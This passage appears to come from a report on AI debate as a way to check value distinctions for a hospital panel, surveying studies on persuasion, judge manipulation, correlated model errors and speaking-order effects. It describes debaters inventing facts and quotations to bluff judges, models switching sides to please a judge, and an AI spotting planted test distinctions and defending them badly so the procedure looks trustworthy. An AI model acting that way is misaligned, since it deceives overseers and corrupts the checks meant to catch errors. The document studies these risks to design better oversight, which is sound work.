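But equal skill may help the dishonest debater more. Participants in the persuasion study mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. How often a persuader was wrong had almost no relation to whether people thought it had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. A debater willing to invent facts can also keep adding claims after a truthful debater has run out. Suppose each side has 100 words, the dishonest debater makes five false claims, and refuting each one takes 40 words. The honest debater can refute only two of the five, with 20 words left for its own case.

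An opponent helps to some extent. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, which suggests the second debater offset some of the first one's influence. Nobody in the persuasion study challenged a false claim, so that study doesn't show what people would do after seeing one refuted.

If both sides use the same rhetorical tricks, the effects might cancel out on average, but Liu and colleagues had no debates of this kind. Judges could become less accurate even if neither side gained, because they would have to find the relevant evidence in two manipulative speeches instead of one. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is right, a debater can often choose among several truthful ways of winning and so influence what else the judge comes to believe.

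### Screening and training judges

A hospital could test potential judges on practice debates and choose those who notice planted flaws. The people in Liu and colleagues' study who spotted the manipulated side chose it about half the time, so a panel of such people might be harder to manipulate. But noticing one kind of trick may not help with another. Choosing people who know the subject may not be enough either, since in the persuasion study AI still led human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less.

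The practice debates should contain factual or logical flaws, such as a misquoted record or a word that changes meaning partway through an argument. If they were about whether a reply like the one about the tumour is honest, the hospital would be selecting people who already agreed with whoever wrote the test.

Judges would need more training than a quick exercise. The manipulations still influenced Liu and colleagues' participants after a practice round with immediate feedback. The researchers suggest that judges should assess the evidence, the logic and the answers to objections before choosing a winner. They report that checklists and similar aids have made court decisions more consistent, but consistent judges can all make the same mistake. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a checklist makes judges of AI debates more accurate.

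Of the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, and the others 46 per cent. But the stories with clear physical clues may have been easier, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that directing people to such evidence would help. In a debate about B, the nearest equivalent to physical evidence is probably what the patient believed after reading the reply. A checklist could ask every judge to write that down before voting.

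### More rounds and shorter speeches

A debater can answer false objections if it gets another turn. The DeepMind team tested this by turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff, often inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, accuracy rose almost to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply. In early experiments with the normal judge, the extra turn brought no benefit.

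If an opponent could bluff the panel as easily as the critic bluffed the weakened judge, A's defender would need a chance to reply. But more rounds don't guarantee better judgments. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer's replies included text in capital letters and accusations against the critic, and in Arcadia's experiment, a reply made the results worse on formal proofs.

Limiting speech length has better support. It stopped the DeepMind critic from overwhelming the judge, and together with slower replies it removed AI's advantage over coached human debaters. The DeepMind researchers warn that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. This would matter less for B, since the nurse and blood thinner case can be described in fewer than 100 words. For a distinction that needs more explanation, the hospital could allow longer speeches but limit the number of separate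 claims.

### Juries

A debater that exploits one judge's weakness may fail with a judge who doesn't share it. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking for this reason. In their experiments, though, voting raised accuracy among people but not among AI models, which often make the same mistakes as one another.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

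$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent votes. On one dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth no more than about 2.6.

On that dataset, the nine models together were right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel. When all nine models agreed on an answer in the first dataset, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar ability would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

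People's votes may be more independent. The same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes for human annotators, depending on the dataset, but they did simple language tasks without debaters. Adding AI judges to a panel of clinicians may not make the panel much harder to manipulate, because models and people may share some weaknesses. Liu and colleagues chose manipulations that had worked on at least one model, and these also influenced people.

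### Voting again later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is a good reason to ask a panel to vote again some months after a debate.

Judges may forget good arguments as well as bad ones. A panel that had rejected B could accept it again only because its members had forgotten the nurse. Before the second vote, the hospital could give members the disputed cases to read, without either debater's speeches.

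## Debates on moral questions that have no answer key

Liu and colleagues could tell when a debater had misled people because each of their detective stories had a known culprit. A hospital panel voting on Distinction B has no known answer to check its vote against. Two studies from October 2025 held debates on moral questions that also lack an answer key. Both used only AI models, so they show how debaters behave and how much the format matters, but not how people judge the arguments.

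### Four debaters and one judge

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) started with 300 questions. Of these, 250 described moral choices, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than he has. The other 50 asked for opinions on disputed subjects, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

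The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before any debate, the researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145 questions. This made the prior views more reliable but probably removed many of the hardest questions.

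A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged all the debates. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In *simultaneous* debates, the debaters wrote each turn without seeing what the other was writing, and every model argued both sides. In *sequential* debates, the first debater chose a side. The second took the other side and could read each of the first debater's statements before replying.

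**Debaters prefer the side they think the judge favours.** Models abandoned their prior view much more often when they read a description of a judge who would disagree with it than when they read no description (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). For example, a model that put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and sympathised with vigilantes. The descriptions were fictional, because the researchers had told the real judge to stay objective.

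Facing an opponent did not reliably discourage models from switching sides. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. This matters for the 2018 rules because they let debaters choose their own answers. An AI that knows its judges are clinicians might defend B because it expects them to like that answer. The hospital could assign the sides, or tell the debaters nothing about the panel, but an AI trained on the panel's verdicts would learn the panel's preferences anyway.

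**The second speaker has an advantage.** Each pair of models was compared over 290 sequential debates. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, with less than a 3 per cent chance of winning 162 or more. The second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini.

Carro and colleagues attribute the second speaker's advantage to the extra chance to reply and the last word. They had each model open some of the debates, so the advantage can't come from one model always speaking second. But another explanation is possible, which the study didn't test. When both models chose the side that the fictional judge would like, whichever model opened argued that side. The second speaker then argued the side that the models themselves had preferred beforehand, and the real judge may have preferred it too.

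Liu and colleagues' human judges, by contrast, seemed to favour the first speaker. A hospital therefore can't assume it knows which speaker will benefit from the order.

**Models persuade better when they defend what they already hold.** The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater rated *E*<sub>1</sub> should beat one rated *E*<sub>2</sub> with probability

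$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

In simultaneous debates, o3 had the highest rating (110.7), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (12.9), GPT-4o (−35.3) and Gemini (−88.3). All four were rated higher when arguing for their prior view than against it. In sequential debates, the overall ratings of o3 (107.6) and Claude Sonnet 4 (6.0) imply that o3 would win 64 per cent of debates between them, but their ratings were almost equal when each argued for its prior view.

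Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, where lying means defending something one doesn't believe. But a debater can sincerely believe something false. A model convinced of B would have the same advantage in defending it as a model convinced of the old label would have in attacking it.

The judge's own opinions could also produce this result. In simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and the arguments in both orders. On average, 84.5 per cent of those verdicts favoured the same side. A judge who flipped a coin would average about 58 per cent. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. If the judge shared most of the debaters' views, debaters would win more often when defending those views even if they argued no better. Looking only at questions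 on which the debaters disagreed with each other would help separate the two explanations.

**GPT-5-chat rated arguments against a model's prior view higher in quality.** The researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that a model had written on the same question, one for its prior view and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the prior view as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also rated them as slightly more aggressive (p = 0.0027).

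So the arguments with better marks won less often. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce a more elaborate case, as lying does in people, but they aren't sure whether this applies to AI. Another possible explanation is that the judge mostly followed its own opinion, so good arguments for a side it rejected still lost. Either way, a hospital shouldn't assume that B faced effective opposition just because a reviewer found the opponent's speeches clear and well supported.

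### When the opponent shares the concept

The second premise is that the opponent will state the flaw it finds. If both debaters are copies of the model that drew Distinction B, the opponent also classifies the reply about the tumour as honest, so it has to argue against its own view to attack B. If the third finding reflects how well models argue, and not just what the judge believes, this opponent is at a disadvantage.

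Suppose an opponent that didn't share the concept would defeat B in 70 per cent of debates. If sharing it lowered the opponent's rating by 100 Elo points, the opponent would defeat B in only 57 per cent. B's survival would then partly reflect what the model already believed. The same applies to A, so both refinements and errors would survive more easily.

This is an inference from the study, not one of its results. Its models never debated copies of themselves, and none had drawn the distinctions they argued about. They also had no training in debate. A model rewarded for winning may learn to argue well for positions it rejects, which would reduce the handicap.

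Training may help less with finding the objection. An AI can know what clinicians mean by "dishonest" without using the word their way. It could therefore work out that the nurse in the blood-thinner case would feel deceived, but if it treats every true statement as honest, it has less reason to look for that case.

A hospital could estimate the handicap by adding a second model that keeps the old label. It would first check both models' views with repeated and reworded questions, as Carro and colleagues did. Each model would then defend and attack B. Suppose the two models are equally skilled, the arguments for and against B are equally persuasive, and a model loses 100 points when it argues against its own view. B would then do as follows.

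| Defends B | Attacks B | Debates that B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Model that drew B | Its own copy | 64% |
| Model that keeps the old label | Its own copy | 36% |
| Model that drew B | Model that keeps the old label | 50% |
| Model that keeps the old label | Model that drew B | 50% |

The gap between 64 and 36 per cent would show the handicap. If one model were more skilled than the other, the last two figures would move in opposite directions, so their average would still be a reasonable estimate of how B would do without the handicap. The judge's own preference for one side would remain whichever models debated.

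### Would another company's model be a better critic?

Using a different model as the opponent may be only a partial remedy, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

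Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points once the researchers allowed for other differences. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A critic from another company would therefore avoid some of the first model's errors but probably not most of them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar problem in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

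*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for opponents. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and voting helped no more than it did with Kohli's judges. But a debate needs only one opponent to raise the right objection, even when a vote would discard that model's answer. A hospital could therefore collect objections from several models and put the strongest to the panel. The hospital would still have to recognise the strongest objection, and with 15 models, some of the right answers that only one model gave were probably lucky guesses.

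People may be a better source of objections, if their errors about honesty are as independent as their forecasting errors. Some people sincerely defend the old label, including some of the nurses who applied it. The hospital could ask these defenders and some patients to write down what is wrong with B, then have the AI opponent argue their case. This would also follow more closely Mill's advice to hear objections from people who believe them.

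All these figures on shared errors come from questions of fact or prediction. Whether a different model makes a better critic of a value distinction remains open.

### A thousand everyday dilemmas

Models may differ more on moral questions. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those that most divided commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

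When each model worked alone, GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in about 76 per cent of the dilemmas, Claude in 52 per cent and Gemini in 27 per cent. So another company's model might well reject the concept behind a distinction, even if the two models make many of the same factual mistakes.

The models then discussed the dilemmas, mostly in pairs, for up to four rounds. They had no assigned sides and no judge, and they stopped when they agreed. They were instructed to put the correct verdict ahead of agreement.

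Telling Gemini in its instructions that it would deliberate with another model changed its answers, even before it had read anything from that model. It blamed only the other party in about 51 per cent of dilemmas, compared with 27 per cent without that instruction.

The format had a large effect on which model changed its verdict. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1 per cent of dilemmas when paired with Claude and 0.6 per cent when paired with Gemini. Claude changed its verdict in 28.2 per cent of its discussions with GPT-4.1, and Gemini did so in 41.2 per cent.

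When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 agreed much more readily. If Claude spoke first, nearly 90 per cent of their discussions ended in the first round because GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict. If GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40 per cent ended that quickly. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each time GPT-4.1 saw a verdict earlier in the same round, its odds of giving that verdict rose about ninefold. The odds rose about fivefold for Gemini and hardly changed for Claude.

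Speaking order also affected discussions among all three models. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70 per cent of the dilemmas ended with the verdict GPT-4.1 usually preferred, that the other party was entirely to blame. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The researchers also had another model identify up to five values in each explanation. GPT-4.1 more often cited personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini more often cited empathy and constructive discussion. Models shared about three of their five values when they agreed on a verdict, and fewer when they disagreed. When models moved from disagreement to agreement during a discussion, the values they cited became more alike. These patterns held whether the models answered at the same time or in turn.

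This does not necessarily mean that the models were coming to share reasons as well as verdicts. When the researchers told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding, GPT-4.1 cited that value in 48 per cent of its messages to Gemini, up from 24 per cent, but the course of the discussions hardly changed. Models can evidently change the values they cite without deciding differently. If two AIs both approve A and cite respect for patients, that is weak evidence that respect for patients persuaded either of them.

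In one version of the experiment, the models were told to prioritize convincing their partner, which made the exchange more like an adversarial debate. They changed their verdicts less, and the share of dilemmas that Claude and GPT-4.1 failed to resolve rose from 9.4 to 18.4 per cent.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once and used models that are now old, so newer models may behave differently. Still, a hospital that used AI judges could get different verdicts on B by changing only the speaking order.

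### The missing experiments with people

Neither study used human judges. Carro and colleagues count this as a limitation, particularly because a judge's prior beliefs matter so much on subjective questions. Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues in 2026, ran experiments with people, but on factual questions. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people judged AI debates on moral questions.

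*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* called for experiments on value-laden questions in 2019. It proposed using people as debaters as well as judges, because the AI of the time couldn't debate in ordinary language. OpenAI, where both authors worked, said it was starting the research and hiring social scientists. Barnes and colleagues ran debates at OpenAI with people in every role, but the questions were about physics.

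Moral questions are difficult to use under the paper's own requirements. A good test question needs a known answer, a plausible wrong answer and some facts that the judge can check, and the debaters should know more about it than the judge. A question about Distinction A has a plausible answer on each side and facts to check, such as when the patient made her request. But it has no known answer, and the debaters may not know more about honesty than the panel does. The paper acknowledges that researchers may struggle to find questions that test ethical biases and also have reliable answers.

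### Checks that could stand in for accuracy

Without an answer key, a hospital can still check whether its panel's verdict has properties that a reflective endorsement should have. The table lists five possible checks. Its claims are inferences, since nobody seems to have tried these checks together on a moral debate.

| Check | Criterion it measures | What passing would show | How a skilled persuader could still pass |
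|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict with the speaking order swapped | Stability under changes in presentation | The order did not decide the verdict. | Use a misleading argument that works in either position. |
| Same verdict with other debaters | The best objections heard, and stability | One debater's skill or views did not decide the verdict. | Exploit a blind spot that all the debaters share. |
| Same verdict after a delay | Stability | The verdict did not depend on the immediate effect of the speeches. | Use an example that people remember after they have forgotten the reply. |
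| Consistent application to new cases | Full relevant information, in part | The panel understands what it approved. | Propose a crude rule that is easy to apply. |
| Rejection of planted bad distinctions | The best objections heard | The debate can expose errors like the planted ones. | Defend the plants badly, or propose an error that is harder to spot. |

The hospital should use simultaneous debates to test whether the order of the speeches affects approval, because those speeches can be shown in either order. In a sequential debate, later speeches answer earlier ones, so they wouldn't make sense in reverse. Each judge should see only one order. If the order changed approval from 60 to 40 per cent, the hospital would need about 100 judges per order to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A panel of twelve could easily miss an effect that large.

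Judges who ignore the debate will also pass, so the hospital should record their opinions beforehand. If their votes match those opinions, the speeches had little influence on the verdict. The speeches may also have had little influence on Claude 3.5 Haiku's consistent verdicts.

Suppose two panels, each right 70 per cent of the time, hear different debaters argue about the same distinction. If their errors are independent, both will be right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent, so when they agree they will be right about 84 per cent of the time. Shared errors make their agreement weaker evidence, so the second debate should include debaters that didn't already share the concept and judges from outside the profession.

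A second vote months later could also test whether approval survives disclosure, which none of the five checks measures by itself. Before that vote, the hospital could show half the judges how the AI had produced its case, including the drafts it had rejected. If approval fell only in that half, the disclosure would be the likely reason.

The judges should all know from the start that an AI drew the distinction. Otherwise, the hospital might mistake a general distrust of AI for a reaction to this history. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared how AI and other people influence moral decisions. One participant thought AI wasn't yet developed enough to trust on such questions, while others who dealt with a reasoning model tried to be more rational themselves. Either reaction could change a judge's vote about B without the judge reconsidering B's merits.

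*Applying the distinction to new cases.* Suppose two panel members classify 20 new replies. Under B they agree on 19, because they only have to look for false statements. Under A they agree on 16, because they disagree about whether four old requests still apply. B therefore scores higher on consistency, even though B is the error and A is the refinement.

The hospital should therefore ask the judges whether each reply misled the patient about something she wanted to know before having them apply the distinction. If they say that eight of the replies that count as honest under B misled patients in this way, they have learned something about B that they may not have known when they approved it. A persuader might prepare for this by teaching the judges to say that these patients misled themselves. For comparison, the hospital should also ask the first question of judges who never heard the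 debate.

The human experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't settle whether a correction on one question carries over to another, so a hospital shouldn't assume its panel will pass this check.

*Planting bad distinctions* is the check that comes closest to an answer key. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that for debates between experts, an answer the experts agree on is good enough for a useful experiment, although only approximately true. Similarly, a hospital could plant distinctions that almost everyone would reject on reflection. One such distinction might count a false statement as honest if the patient never finds out. A subtler one might copy A but let the patient's insurer request silence.

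The hospital should also plant sound distinctions, or a panel could pass by rejecting everything. It needs to plant quite a few distinctions, because even if the panel rejects all 20 bad ones, its true rate of approving such errors could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval).

An AI may recognise the plants. Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite studies in which models could tell that somebody was evaluating them and changed their behaviour. A model trying to get B approved could defend the plants badly, so that the panel would reject them and the procedure would look reliable. The hospital could make this harder by giving the AI the same reward for winning whichever distinction it defends, and by writing the plants in the same style as real proposals.

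Planted errors also can't represent errors that nobody has recognised yet. Many doctors in the mid-twentieth century thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. A panel of doctors today would probably reject that view because of their training, without needing the debate, so their success would reveal little about how they would handle an error that doctors still consider respectable.

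Researchers could test the first four checks on factual questions with known answers, such as claims about masks or supersonic aircraft, and see whether the verdicts that pass are right more often than the rest. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly says that a method for choosing good judges ideally wouldn't need known answers, but that researchers need some to learn whether the method works.

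A check that works for claims about masks might fail for questions about honesty. The paper leaves open whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in another. It suggests that a comparison, such as one debate format being reliably better than another, may carry over to new settings more easily than an accuracy figure. A hospital could make that comparison on its own subject by giving the same planted distinctions to two panels, one that hears debates and one that hears only the AI's case.
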